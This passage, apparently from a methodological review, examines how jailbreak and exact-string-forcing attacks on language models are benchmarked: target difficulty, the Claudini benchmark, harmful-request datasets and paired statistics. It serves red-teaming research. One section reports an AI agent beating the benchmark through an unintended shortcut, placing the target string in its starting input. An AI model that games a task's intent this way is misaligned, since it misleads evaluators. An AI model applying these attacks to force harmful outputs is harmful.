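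The rest of the input also affects how hard an output is to force, because the loss is conditional on everything in $C(x)$. In another test on the same 100 requests, GCG's success rate against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ranged from 71% to 85% across reasonable choices of chat formatting, numerical precision and token filtering. It fell to 47% without the system prompt.

### Choosing easy or hard target classes for images

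Researchers who attack image classifiers have long distinguished between untargeted and targeted attacks. Both make small changes to an image, but an untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier chooses any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to make it choose a particular one, which is harder.

Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, compared their attack, BASES, with four earlier ones on 1,000 images. The table gives the results for one classifier, VGG-19, with the average number of queries per image.

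| Attack | Success, any wrong class | Queries | Success, specified class | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF | 93.5% | 156 | almost 0% | – |
| ODS | 99.9% | 38 | 49.0% | 261 |
| GFCS | 100.0% | 14 | 89.1% | 101 |
| TREMBA | 99.7% | 2.4 | 89.2% | 92 |
| BASES | 99.8% | 1.2 | 95.9% | 3.0 |

When any wrong class counts as a success, the success rates of four of the attacks are within half a percentage point of one another. When the attacks are targeted, meaning they must produce a specified class, their success rates range from 49.0% to 95.9%. The order also changes slightly, since ODS succeeds more often than BASES on the first task but much less often on the second. Cai and colleagues therefore focused on targeted attacks in their main results.

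Targeted attacks also vary in difficulty. A classifier gives each class a confidence score, and researchers can use these scores to choose a target class for each image. The easiest target is the wrong class with the highest score, and the hardest is the class with the lowest. A random class usually falls somewhere in between. Cai and colleagues used the dataset's own target classes in their main experiments, but they also analysed the easiest and hardest targets by confidence. The scores come from the unmodified image, so they do not depend on the attacks being compared.

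An untargeted attack resembles a jailbreak on a harmful request, where many different responses count as success, while a targeted attack resembles forcing an exact string. By analogy, researchers could sort target strings by their loss before any attack and report results separately for easy, random and hard strings. The analogy is imperfect because a string that is very unlikely at first may still be easy to force if the attack can include a copy of it. Researchers would need to check the initial loss against attack results before relying on it as a measure of difficulty.

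### Targets with a known solution

An attack's failure to force a string is little evidence that the attack is weak unless some input could have succeeded. Carlini and colleagues addressed this in *Are Aligned Neural Networks Adversarially Aligned?* (2023) by building test cases known to have a solution, so any failure could be blamed on the attack. Geiping and colleagues later cited the paper for the limited effectiveness of the optimisers then available, but considered this a temporary setback because stronger optimisers soon followed.

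A simple way to build such a test is to choose an input, record the model's greedy output, and use that output as the target string. The original input is then a solution, which the experimenter can hide from the attack. Its loss is an upper bound on $\mathcal{L}^*$, so if an attack ends with a much higher loss, the difference must come from the optimiser.

Even if every target has an input known to produce it, a test may not be representative. The outputs a model produces for a chosen set of inputs may be much easier to force than the strings an attacker would want. The inputs that produce a target may also be so rare that no practical search could find one, in which case every attack fails and the test cannot rank the attacks. Targets that some attacks can reach and others can't are more informative.

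In their second run, Hayase and colleagues found 40-token prompts that forced all 39 of the strings the 20-token attack had failed to force. This did not show that a 20-token solution existed for any of them, so the original failures still cannot be attributed to the optimiser alone.

### The random-target benchmark in *Claudini*

*Claudini* (March 2026, since revised) uses random strings to compare optimisers. Each target consists of 10 tokens drawn uniformly from the model's vocabulary, excluding control tokens and sequences that change when converted to text and back. The attack has 15 tokens and a budget of $10^{17}$ floating-point operations (FLOPs). The input contains no harmful request or other text besides the attack. The score is the average loss on targets that the agents did not see while developing their methods.

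The main argument for this design is that random tokens have no meaning to exploit. An attack on a harmful request may do well because it includes a trick for avoiding refusals, or because its target opening happens to suit the model, but neither helps with a random string. All the strings have the same length, and none is a familiar phrase that safety training might have taught the model to avoid. The benchmark therefore comes closer to measuring the optimiser alone than a set of harmful requests does.

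The design also addresses the problem of unsolvable targets. The attack is five tokens longer than the target string, so it has room for the whole string and a short instruction to repeat it. The paper treats this as showing that the task is achievable, but it shows only that there is room for a solution. Whether a given model will repeat every string from so short an instruction has to be tested.

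Random strings still differ in difficulty. Untuned GCG had an average loss of 4.15 on Llama 2, with a standard deviation of 1.3, although some of this variation probably reflects luck in the search. Comparisons should therefore use the same random strings for every attack, though a small sample could still favour one attack. Generating strings the same way also does not make the task equally hard on every model. A model that assigns equal probability to every token has a loss 0.69 higher per token if its vocabulary is twice as large. *Claudini* averages losses over five models, which can give more weight to models with generally high losses, but it also reports each attack's median rank across the models, which avoids that problem.

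An average loss also does not show how many strings an attack forced. If an attack reaches a loss of 0.05 on nine strings and 2.2 on a tenth, its average is about 0.27, and most of that comes from the one failure. The attacks with the lowest averages in the benchmark have standard deviations larger than their means, so their averages may also come mostly from a few failures. Reporting the share of exact matches alongside the loss would show how often each attack succeeded.

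### The shortcut that solved the benchmark

One of the agents, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, got around the intended task within eight attempts. It put the target string itself into the starting input, where the string could fit because the attack is longer than the target. The table compares the result with those of other methods on Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Method | Average loss on unseen targets |
|---|---|
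| Strongest published attack, default settings | 4.02 |
| The same attack after automatic tuning | 2.45 |
| GPT-5.5, best method without the shortcut | 2.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, best method | 0.26 |
| Kimi K2.6, best method | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5, with the shortcut | 0.04 |

The researchers describe the shortcut as valid but unintended. They left it out of the main comparison and told the agent not to use it again, because they wanted to find better optimisers rather than better starting points. That decision is reasonable, but the result undermines part of the argument for random targets. According to the paper, any method that succeeds on an incompressible string must genuinely optimise the loss. But a model can copy a random string without finding any pattern in it, so incompressibility doesn't prevent this shortcut.

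The five spare tokens that make a solution likely also leave room for the shortcut of telling the model to repeat the string, but removing them would create a worse problem. If the attack were shorter than the string, the counting limit would make nearly all random targets impossible. If the two were the same length, the limit would not rule targets out, but the attack would have no room for an instruction to repeat the string, and there would be no other reason to expect a solution. An experimenter who wants solvable random targets therefore has to allow room for copying and restrict how attacks may use it.

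The shortcut does have one benefit for the benchmark, which is that it gives much better evidence than the length argument that the targets are solvable, at least on Qwen. An average loss of 0.04 corresponds to a probability of about 67% for a 10-token string. Inputs with very low losses must therefore exist for most of these targets, and the strongest published attack's loss of 4.02 comes almost entirely from failing to find them. The other four models have no such check, so some of their remaining loss could still come from the difficulty of the strings themselves.

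Hayase and colleagues used almost the same technique two years earlier, starting their attack from repeated copies of the target. They presented this as an improvement, which was legitimate because they wanted to know whether their attack could make a real system output harmful strings. Whether copying counts as cheating depends on the claim. It is fair when the claim is that a complete attack is stronger, because the starting point is part of the attack. To support a claim about the optimiser, every method should start from the same input or draw its start in the same way. Starting every method from a copy of the target would meet that requirement, but on Qwen it would leave almost no loss for the optimisers to remove.

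### Published attacks without their task-specific parts

To compare optimisers on random strings, the researchers also had to change some of the 33 published attacks in the benchmark. They list nine as having components designed for jailbreaking, such as penalties for refusals, extra weight on the first word of a compliant answer, and judges that score the harmfulness of a response. They removed most of these components and gave the attacks a standard loss over the whole target string.

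Best-of-N shows how much this can alter a method. The original tries independent variations of an input and uses a judge to assess the responses. The benchmark version has no judge. It changes its best input so far and keeps any change that lowers the loss. Its average loss across the five models was 15.73, among the worst in the benchmark, even though the original is an effective jailbreak. REINFORCE-GCG normally learns from a judge's scores, but in the benchmark it learns from the share of tokens that match the target. When the target is random, that share is close to zero for almost every response. REINFORCE-GCG also finished near the bottom, probably because it had so little to learn from.

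Two of the adapted attacks, AttnGCG and DeGCG, kept components that the paper describes as motivated by jailbreaking, because these were the main contributions of the original methods. Keeping them was probably fairer to those attacks than removing them, but the benchmark therefore does not always compare optimisers alone.

*Claudini* cautions that a method with a poor result here is not necessarily weak, since it may rely on mechanisms that do not carry over to random strings. An earlier test by Hayase and colleagues supports this. They adapted AutoDAN, an effective jailbreak attack, to force exact harmful strings on Vicuna 7B. One version succeeded on 1 of 574 strings and the other on none, while their own attack succeeded on 79%. The budgets were unequal, because AutoDAN's default settings allowed only about as many queries as 128 rounds of their attack, which could run for up to 500.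 Even so, a difference that large suggests that an attack can be good at jailbreaking but poor at forcing exact strings.

The ranking on random strings is therefore evidence about how well each adapted optimiser lowers the loss within a fixed budget. Some of the agents' methods also did well on a prompt-injection task, but the shortcut did worse there than the tuned published attacks. To rank the published attacks as jailbreaks, an experimenter would have to restore the parts that the benchmark removed and test the restored attacks on harmful requests.

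## How datasets choose their targets and what each result should report

When researchers take requests from a public dataset, its compilers' choices about what to include partly determine how hard the targets are. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) criticises the datasets then in use and introduces a replacement. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares 17 attacks on eight models, using a dataset compiled for that purpose. The table compares these two datasets with AdvBench and HarmBench.

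| | AdvBench | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | Chu and colleagues' set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 520 | 200 in the standard subset, 320 in the text test set | 313 | 160 |
| Origin and selection | Generated by a language model | Compiled by the benchmark's developers | 221 new, 92 from seven earlier sources; all distinct, answerable and refused by leading models | From earlier sets or generated by a language model; two people checked each one |
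| Categories | None | Six in the standard subset, with 19 to 58 requests each | Six, with at least 50 requests each | 16, with ten requests each |
| Target strings | Supplied | Supplied | Requests only | Requests only |
| Known weaknesses | 24 requests ask for bomb-making instructions; others are ill-posed | Uneven categories | Leaves out requests whose answers are hard to find; usage policies may change | Fulfilling many of the requests breaks no policy |

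Two smaller datasets, JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct, have 100 requests each. JailbreakBench also has a public leaderboard (Hossain, Ahad and colleagues, 2026). A language model wrote the MaliciousInstruct requests, and Souly and colleagues point out that GPT-4 readily answers one of them, a question about a drug that is legal in many places. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the MaliciousInstruct requests unchanged to Llama 2 chat models, about 20% of single responses counted as successes.

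Repetition gives some topics extra weight. An attack that works on bomb-making requests gains up to 4.6 percentage points on AdvBench from that topic alone. The 24 bomb-making requests also provide less evidence than 24 unrelated ones, because an attack that succeeds on one will probably succeed on most of the others.

Souly and colleagues chose StrongREJECT's requests so that moderately capable models could answer them and a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. This removes most requests that a model would fail for lack of knowledge, so a failure on StrongREJECT is more likely to come from a refusal or from the attack garbling the request. However, the results are weak evidence of how attacks perform on requests that need expert knowledge.

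Studies that name the same dataset can use different requests. Zou and colleagues described AdvBench as 500 instructions and 500 strings, but later studies used 520 instructions and 574 strings. Hughes and colleagues attacked 159 HarmBench requests. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) used the 200 in the standard subset. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) used 320, at least 120 of which must come from outside that subset.

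Smaller selections are even harder to identify. Nguyen and colleagues compared attacks on 50 AdvBench requests. Neyroud and Corley (2026), in *GCG Attack on a Diffusion LLM*, also used 50, but chose them only from requests that their target model had failed to fulfil. The description "50 requests from AdvBench" fits both sets, although the second excludes the easiest requests.

### The 160 requests and their high baselines

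Chu and colleagues wanted broader coverage than earlier datasets, so they drew up 16 categories from the usage policies of five companies and put ten requests in each. Two people checked that every request violated the policy for its category. They then sent all 160 requests to eight models without an attack. The direct-request baseline, the share of these requests a model fulfilled, ranged from 31% for Llama 2 to 52% for Vicuna, and was 38% for GPT-4.

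Most of these successes came from six categories: disclosure of AI use, impersonation, political activities, adult content, well-being, and unauthorised professional practice. Averaged over the eight models, the baseline success rate was between 78% and 94% in each of the six and no higher than 34% in any other category. The comparison below averages the published category figures.

| Categories | Requests | No attack | Average over the attacks |
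|---|---|---|---|
| Six with high baselines | 60 | 85% | 64% |
| The other ten | 100 | 15% | 43% |
| All 16 | 160 | 41% | 51% |

The average attack adds 10 percentage points over the whole set, which combines a gain of about 28 points in the categories where models usually refuse with a loss of about 21 in those where they usually answer. In the second group, an attack has few refusals to overcome but can still garble the request. On Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the average attack did worse than no attack across all 160 requests. This is probably because the set contains many requests that need no jailbreak, rather than because jailbreaks make these models safer.

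A permissive model also answers harmful requests, so a high baseline alone does not show that the requests are harmless. Someone has to read them, as Chouldechova and colleagues did for two of the high-baseline categories. The adult-content requests included questions about how to use dating apps and how subscription websites charge customers. Under any reasonable reading, the companies' policies do not forbid answering those questions.

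For political activities, they compared all ten requests with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time of the original study. Fulfilling one request would clearly violate the policy, and fulfilling two others clearly would not. The other seven were borderline, often because they asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden, such as write campaign material, and a model can say yes without writing any. Llama 3 refused the one clear violation.

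Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented them as a failure to enforce an explicit prohibition. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading, and their reading of the requests supports this criticism. The number of borderline cases depends on how strictly one reads a single company's policy, but Souly and colleagues had found the same problem in earlier datasets. When filtering those datasets, they removed whole categories on politics, lobbying and unlawful professional practice because models almost always answered the requests.

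### Dropping requests that the model answers without an attack

One remedy is to remove every request that the target model fulfils without an attack. Neyroud and Corley did this before testing GCG on LLaDA, a model that generates text by repeatedly filling in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The base version of LLaDA gave non-harmful responses to 487 of the 520 AdvBench requests (93.65%), and they attacked a sample of 50 of these.

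This rule gives each target model a different set of requests. Vicuna would face only 38 of Nguyen and colleagues' 50 requests, because it fulfilled the other 12 without an attack, while Llama 2 and Qwen3 would face all 50. Vicuna, the most permissive model, would get the hardest test, so comparing the models would make it look more robust than it is.

StrongREJECT avoids this by filtering once, with a fixed panel of nine models. Souly and colleagues took requests from earlier datasets and removed those that any model in the panel readily answered, so every later study starts from the same requests. However, this filtering also ensures that the nine models have baselines close to zero on the remaining requests. A model outside the panel may have a higher baseline only because nobody removed the requests it answers, so comparing its baseline with that of GPT-4o, which was in the panel, would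 be unfair.

A second problem with this rule is that one refusal does not prove that a request is hard. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Chu and colleagues' 160 requests to Llama 2 7B without an attack, sampling 50 responses to each at a temperature of 2.0, which makes the output very variable. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests, compared with 31% in Chu and colleagues' test of single responses. The two studies used different judges and sampling settings, so the difference is only approximate. Still, it suggests that about half of the requests could pass a filter based on one response and then succeed through repeated sampling alone.

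Suppose the model answers a certain request 5% of the time. The request has a 95% chance of passing the filter, after which at least one of 50 further attempts will succeed with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%.$$

Sending each of these requests unchanged 50 times would therefore succeed on about 92% of them, even though they had passed a filter meant to keep only requests that need an attack.

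It is better to keep every request and report the direct-request baseline next to each attack's result, giving the direct requests as many attempts as the attack. Readers can then see how much the attack adds and can still exclude the easy requests if they have a reason to.

### Keeping only requests on which an earlier attack failed

Researchers may also want a harder set because existing attacks succeed on most requests. If they build it from requests that an earlier attack failed on, that attack scores zero on it by construction, so any other attack can only match or beat it.

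In an invented example, attacks A and B are each run once on the same 100 requests. Both succeed on 40 requests, only A on 20, only B on 10, and neither on 30, so A's success rate is 60% and B's is 50%. Suppose a researcher keeps only the 40 requests on which A failed. B succeeds on 10 of these, so the researcher will report a success rate of 25% for B and 0% for A. The ranking reverses because the filter discards the 20 requests on which only A succeeded.

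Li and colleagues' results show how large such a gap can look. Their attack makes up to four passes, and each later pass tries a different target string on the requests that are still unbroken. On Vicuna, the first pass succeeded on 248 of the 520 AdvBench requests according to a keyword rule, and the second succeeded on 51 of the remaining 272. On those 272 requests, the first pass therefore scores 0% and the second 19%. But the second pass was never run on the 248 requests that the first had already broken, and some of its successes may come from having another try, so the gap does not show that the second target string is better. Li and colleagues count all the passes as one attack, which is legitimate, but comparing the passes with one another would be a mistake.

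A set built only from the old attack's failures is still useful for measuring something narrower, namely how many of those requests the new attack succeeds on. This matters to an attacker who would use both attacks and to a developer who has already defended against the old one. Papers should label the result a success rate on the old attack's failures and report it beside both attacks' results on the full set.

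### Keeping requests of middling difficulty

Requests on which every attack succeeds or every attack fails do not help distinguish between attacks. Some researchers may therefore prefer to keep only the requests in between, which gives a clearer result from fewer runs but makes the difference between attacks look larger than it would on the full set.

For example, two attacks that follow the Rasch model might have strengths of 0 and 1 and be tested on a set with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard requests, at difficulties of −3, 0 and 3.

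| | Weaker attack | Stronger attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy requests | 95% | 98% | 3 points |
| Middling requests | 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| Hard requests | 5% | 12% | 7 points |
| Whole set | 50% | 61% | 11 points |

A researcher who tested only requests of medium difficulty would rank the attacks correctly but report twice the difference found on the original requests. The result would mislead anyone who wanted to know how often each attack succeeds on the original requests.

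The ranking itself is reliable only while the Rasch model holds. Suppose a new attack does no better than its rivals on ordinary requests but succeeds on a few that no other attack has broken. The filter removes those requests as too hard, which also removes the only evidence that the new attack is an advance. Difficulty also changes over time. Requests that were of middling difficulty for the models and attacks of 2024 may now be easy or impossible, so a set chosen because it separates attacks may gradually stop doing so.

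A filter can appear to select prompts by difficulty without measuring it. Hossain and colleagues combined 125 harmful requests with 912 rewriting strategies to make 114,000 jailbreak prompts, sorted these into four tiers, and kept the tiers labelled "Moderate" and "Optimal". The tiers are based on a score that combines how closely a prompt's meaning matches the original request with how harmful the prompt itself appears. The score is highest when both measures are near the middle of their range. A prompt can score well and still fail on every model, so the labels do not show how often a prompt succeeds. They used the selected prompts to train models that write new jailbreaks, and a rule based on the text may be suitable for that purpose. Anyone who reused the prompts as targets of medium difficulty would first have to measure their difficulty on target models.

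### Reporting each dataset separately

Li and colleagues ran four attacks against four models on both AdvBench and HarmBench, and counted a response as harmful only if two language-model judges agreed that it was. Their own attack came first in every case. The order of two older attacks, nanoGCG and BEAST, depended on the dataset. nanoGCG is a version of GCG that attacks one request at a time, and BEAST searches for its added text without using gradients. The first two results columns below give the published rates, and the last two combine them.

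| Target model | Attack | AdvBench (520) | HarmBench (320) | All 840 requests | Mean of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | nanoGCG | 29.0% | 21.9% | 26.3% | 25.5% |
| Vicuna | BEAST | 24.6% | 43.8% | 31.9% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3 | nanoGCG | 8.5% | 6.9% | 7.9% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3 | BEAST | 4.6% | 12.5% | 7.6% | 8.6% |

On both models, nanoGCG does better on AdvBench and BEAST does better on HarmBench. On Qwen3, the attacks look almost equal when the datasets are combined, and which one leads depends on how they are combined. Pooling all 840 requests puts nanoGCG slightly ahead because AdvBench is the larger dataset, while averaging the two rates puts BEAST ahead. Both figures are correct, but neither way of weighting the datasets has a good justification. Some of the smaller gaps could be sampling error, but BEAST's 22-point lead on HarmBench with Vicuna is too large for that.

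The order of the attacks did not change everywhere. nanoGCG was ahead on both datasets with Llama 2 and Llama 3.2. Atil and colleagues also compared two attacks, and in English the same attack led on both datasets for each of their six models. The size of the lead could still differ greatly between datasets, as with Llama 3.1 8B, where it was 20.5 points on HarmBench and 5.6 on AdvBench.

The evidence conflicts on whether AdvBench or HarmBench is harder, so results can't simply be adjusted for the dataset used. Li and colleagues' own attack succeeded on 72% to 79% of AdvBench requests, depending on the model, but on only 38% to 50% of HarmBench requests. BEAST did better on HarmBench than on AdvBench with all four models. Atil and colleagues found that HarmBench was also easier without an attack. For English requests, GPT-4o gave unsafe responses to 4.0% of HarmBench and 0.19% of AdvBench,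 and the other five models also had higher rates on HarmBench. Their 200 HarmBench requests were not the same set as Li and colleagues' 320, which may explain part of the conflict, but not the difference between BEAST and Li and colleagues' attack, since both were tested on the same requests.

The target strings may explain some of that difference, since each dataset supplies its own and a string that suits one attack may not suit another. Another difference between the datasets is that Li and colleagues' attack failed on all four models for 36.2% of HarmBench requests (about 116) but only 4.6% of AdvBench requests (about 24). The models may refuse those 116 requests very firmly or be too small to fulfil them, or the judges may not consider fulfilling them harmful. Leaving them out would raise the attack's average success rate on HarmBench from 46% to about 72%, close to its 75% on AdvBench.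 But that would again select requests based on the outcomes of an attack under comparison.

The same problem arises within a single dataset when its categories differ in size. The standard subset of HarmBench has 58 requests about illegal activities and 19 about harassment, so a high success rate on the first group raises an attack's overall rate three times as much as the same success rate on the second. An overall rate can still be a useful summary if the results for each dataset and category appear with it.

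### What a report of results should include

To let other researchers check or reweight a comparison, a report should give, for every dataset:

- the version of the dataset, including its release date and total size;
- the split or subset, such as HarmBench's standard subset or its text test set, and how the researchers drew any smaller sample;
- an identifier for every request, and the exact target string if the attack used one;
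- every exclusion and the rule behind it, including the model and the number of responses used to apply the rule, and how the researchers treated requests for which the judge gave no verdict (Li and colleagues kept these in the denominator and counted them as failures);
- the number of requests in each category after exclusions;
- the direct-request baseline for each target model, measured with the same judge and number of attempts as the attacks;
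- the outcome for each combination of request, attack and target model, with failures as well as successes.

The last item is the most useful, because other researchers can use it to calculate all the rates and compare attacks on exactly the same requests. Publishing it need not reveal anything dangerous, since a file of identifiers and outcomes can leave out the attack prompts and the models' responses.

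## Study designs and statistics that hold difficulty constant

A researcher who has the outcome of each attack on each request can compare attacks request by request. This works best if every attack ran on the same requests, against the same model, and with the same budget and judge. No attack can then gain from an easier set of requests, so the researcher does not need to measure difficulty.

Suppose attacks A and B each make one attempt at 100 shared requests.

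| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 50 | 18 |
| A fails | 6 | 26 |

A's success rate is 68% and B's is 56%. The 76 requests on which both attacks had the same result provide no evidence about which is stronger. On the other 24, if the attacks were equally strong, each would be as likely as the other to be the one that succeeded, as in 24 tosses of a coin. The exact McNemar test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6:

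$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{6}\binom{24}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{24} \approx 0.023.$$

The usual test for two separate samples gives about 0.08. It allows for the possibility that one attack happened to draw easier requests, which cannot happen when the requests are shared. The variance of the difference between the rates shows how much this matters. If $p_{AB}$ is the share of requests on which both attacks succeed,

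$$\text{Var}(\hat p_A - \hat p_B) = \frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B) - 2\,(p_{AB} - p_A p_B)}{n}.$$

Here the two attacks both succeed on the same 50% of requests, compared with an expected 38% if their outcomes were independent. The last term therefore cuts the variance by about half. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from 3 to 21 points with pairing and from −1 to 25 without it. Two separate samples would need about 200 requests each to match the precision of 100 shared ones.

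Pairing also helps researchers compare target models. In Li and colleagues' results for their own attack, differences between requests accounted for about half of the variance in outcomes across four models on HarmBench and a quarter on AdvBench. Comparing two of those models on the same requests should reduce the variance by roughly those proportions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that paired comparisons can detect differences several times smaller when researchers also average over repeated answers.

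A paired test can't be calculated from the success rates alone, because it depends on how many requests the two attacks had different outcomes on. With 100 requests, rates of 68% and 56% could come from 12 such requests, all successes for the first attack, which gives a p-value of 0.0005, or from 76 split 44 to 32, which gives about 0.21. On HarmBench with Vicuna, Li and colleagues' attack succeeded on 159 of 320 requests and BEAST on 140. Their separate 95% intervals overlap, and an unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.13. The lead would be significant in a paired test if the outcomes differed on no more than about 80 requests, but the published rates do not show how many differed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing the difference between each pair of models, its standard error and the correlation between their scores, and the same figures would also work for comparing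 attacks.

*A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations and their effect on attack success* (2025) reviewed jailbreak papers from the previous three years and found that only about 5% tested their success rates statistically. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports tests but acknowledges that they are unpaired. When attacks are tried on the same requests, an unpaired test is usually too conservative, so it is more likely to miss a real difference than to indicate a false one.

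The disagreements also show whether two attacks work on different requests. Maple and colleagues ran one attack with several templates. After three rounds against Mistral-7B, the role-play template had succeeded on 53% of requests and the logical-appeal template on 55%, but they succeeded on partly different requests. An attacker could therefore succeed on more requests by using both, which can't be inferred from the two rates alone.

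### When every attack succeeds, or none does

Suppose the researcher adds 100 very easy requests to the example, and both attacks succeed on all of them. The rates become 84% and 78%, so A's lead falls from 12 points to 6. The attacks still disagree on only 24 requests, split 18 to 6, so the McNemar p-value is still 0.023. The extra requests take 200 runs and add no evidence about which attack is stronger. Adding 100 requests on which both attacks fail would have the same effect.

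If most requests are at one of these extremes, the comparison may fail to show a real difference. Under the scoring model that Nguyen and colleagues used, none of the 50 requests succeeded on Llama 2 with AutoDAN, rewriting, or an attack that puts harmful example answers before the request. On Vicuna, the same attacks succeeded on 64%, 64% and 44% of requests, respectively. A tie at zero is weak evidence that attacks are equally strong, because an attack with a true success rate of 7% has about a 3% chance of failing on all 50 requests.

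The same problem appears in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), which used exact McNemar tests to compare two variants of each attack prompt with a defence in place. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, changing the variant reduced one attack's success rate from 52% to 28%. Another attack stayed at 0%, which the paper rightly labels saturated. The paper also calculates Wilson intervals, which remain sensible near 0% and 100%. For 0 successes in 100, the Wilson interval extends to 3.7%, whereas the usual formula gives a margin of zero.

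It is better to keep requests in the results even when success is nearly certain or nearly impossible, and to report the number of disagreements between attacks. It is also better to use a pilot study to choose a target model or budget that avoids these extremes.

### Requests, responses and sampling error

For a single success rate $\hat p$ on $n$ unrelated requests, the approximate 95% margin is

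$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

An attack that succeeds on 50% of 50 requests has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points either way. With 75 successes on 150 requests, the 95% interval still runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, as Beyer and colleagues calculate. Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that the differences between their eight attacks are statistically significant, and some are tiny. On Qwen3, one attack led another by 50% to 46%, a difference of two requests. Eight attacks make 28 pairs, so if all were equally strong and a researcher tested every pair at the 5% level, one or two pairs could appear different by chance. A correction for multiple tests guards against this.

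Sampling more responses per request can add less information than adding requests. With 100 responses to each of 50 requests, treating all 5,000 as independent gives a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points for a rate of 50%. But if the model always answers half of the requests and never answers the rest, the extra responses add no information and the margin is 14 points. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluations, notes that standard errors can more than triple once they account for repeated sampling of the same items. A simple remedy is to calculate the interval by resampling whole requests with all their responses, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does for paraphrased questions.

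Standard errors may also need to account for variation across models and topics. *ASCII Attack* (2026) analysed 43,113 outcomes from 11 models and estimated that the attack raised the log-odds of success by 0.99, with a standard error of 0.025. When the analysis allowed the effect to vary by model and topic, the estimate hardly changed, but the standard error rose to 0.47. An interval adjusted for the small number of models then narrowly included zero. The smaller standard error applies to the effect on those 11 models, and the larger one to claims about models in general.

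Researchers can also treat requests as either a fixed set or a sample from a wider population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), guidance published by the US standards institute NIST, uses models that separate different sources of variation. According to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov, the guidance distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across a wider population of similar ones. If a researcher claims only that attack A beats attack B on a particular set of 100 requests, the selection of requests adds no uncertainty, but randomness in the attacks and responses still does.

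### Stratifying and reweighting unequal sets

When two attacks were tested on different requests and the experiments cannot be repeated, researchers can use stratification, which compares the attacks within groups of requests of similar difficulty. This removes the effect of one set having more easy requests, provided that the requests within each group are about equally hard in both sets. Harm categories are convenient groups because datasets supply them, but requests in the same category may vary greatly in difficulty. Groups based on measured difficulty are better if the measurement did not involve either attack.

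To get one overall figure, the researcher weights the groups in the same way for both attacks. If $w_k$ is the chosen weight of group $k$, and $\hat p_k$ is an attack's success rate on the $n_k$ requests it faced in that group, the reweighted rate and its variance are

$$\hat p_{\text{mix}} = \sum_k w_k\,\hat p_k, \qquad \text{Var}(\hat p_{\text{mix}}) \approx \sum_k w_k^2\,\frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{n_k}.$$

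In the earlier invented example, reweighting to an even mix turned A's 20-point lead into a 7.5-point lead for B. But the 95% interval for B's lead runs from about −4 to 19 points, so we can't conclude that B is stronger. Much of the uncertainty comes from testing A on only 20 hard requests. If A had been tested on none, no choice of weights could have made up for the missing data.

Stratification is also useful when the attacks are tested on the same requests. It shows whether one attack does better at every difficulty level or only on the easy requests, though it cannot make the overall comparison fairer.

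### A regression term for each target

Regression can go further than grouping by giving every request its own term. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) used this design to estimate how jailbreaking changed models' answers to questions about minds:

$$Y_{imq} = \alpha + \beta\,\text{Jailbreak}_{imq} + \gamma_m + \delta_q + \varepsilon_{imq}.$$

Here $Y_{imq}$ is answer $i$ from model $m$ to question $q$. The terms $\gamma_m$ and $\delta_q$ absorb stable differences between models and between questions, so $\beta$ is the average effect of the jailbreak. To compare two attacks, a researcher would replace the jailbreak indicator with an indicator of which attack was used.

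If both attacks ran once on every request, this regression estimates the difference between their success rates, which is 12 points in the paired example, just as subtraction would. The regression is more useful when some results are missing. Suppose A ran on requests 1 to 60 and B on requests 41 to 100. With a separate term for each request, only the 20 shared requests contribute to the comparison. Each of the other 80 was tried with only one attack, so the effect of the attack can't be separated from the effect of the request.

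A mixed model with a random intercept for each request uses all 100 requests, because it assumes that their difficulties come from a common distribution. It also assumes that a request's difficulty is unrelated to which attack was tried on it. If attack A's developers chose easier requests, that assumption is false, and the model will correct only part of the bias.

Mixed models can show how much prompts differ in difficulty. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), the prompt intercepts had a standard deviation of 1.92 in log-odds. If an average prompt succeeded half the time, a prompt one standard deviation easier would succeed 87% of the time, and one standard deviation harder, 13%. The estimated difference between Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o was 0.28, so a modest imbalance in prompt difficulty could have outweighed it. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) found smaller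 standard deviations of 0.76 and 0.64 in two experiments. It uses its mixed model as a summary and relies mainly on paired tests within each prompt.

Logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of success, can exaggerate the difference between attacks if it includes a separate term for every request. In the paired example, 18 disagreements favour A and 6 favour B, so the odds ratio for a given request is 18/6 = 3. Ordinary logistic regression with 100 request terms would give 9, because there are too few outcomes to estimate each term reliably. Conditional logistic regression avoids this error by using only the disagreements.

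### Subtracting the direct-request baseline

Another way to adjust is to subtract the direct-request baseline from the success rate under attack. This removes successes that the attack did not cause, but it does not make two sets of requests equally hard. If no request in the same example succeeds without an attack, both baselines are zero, and subtracting them leaves the misleading 20-point lead unchanged.

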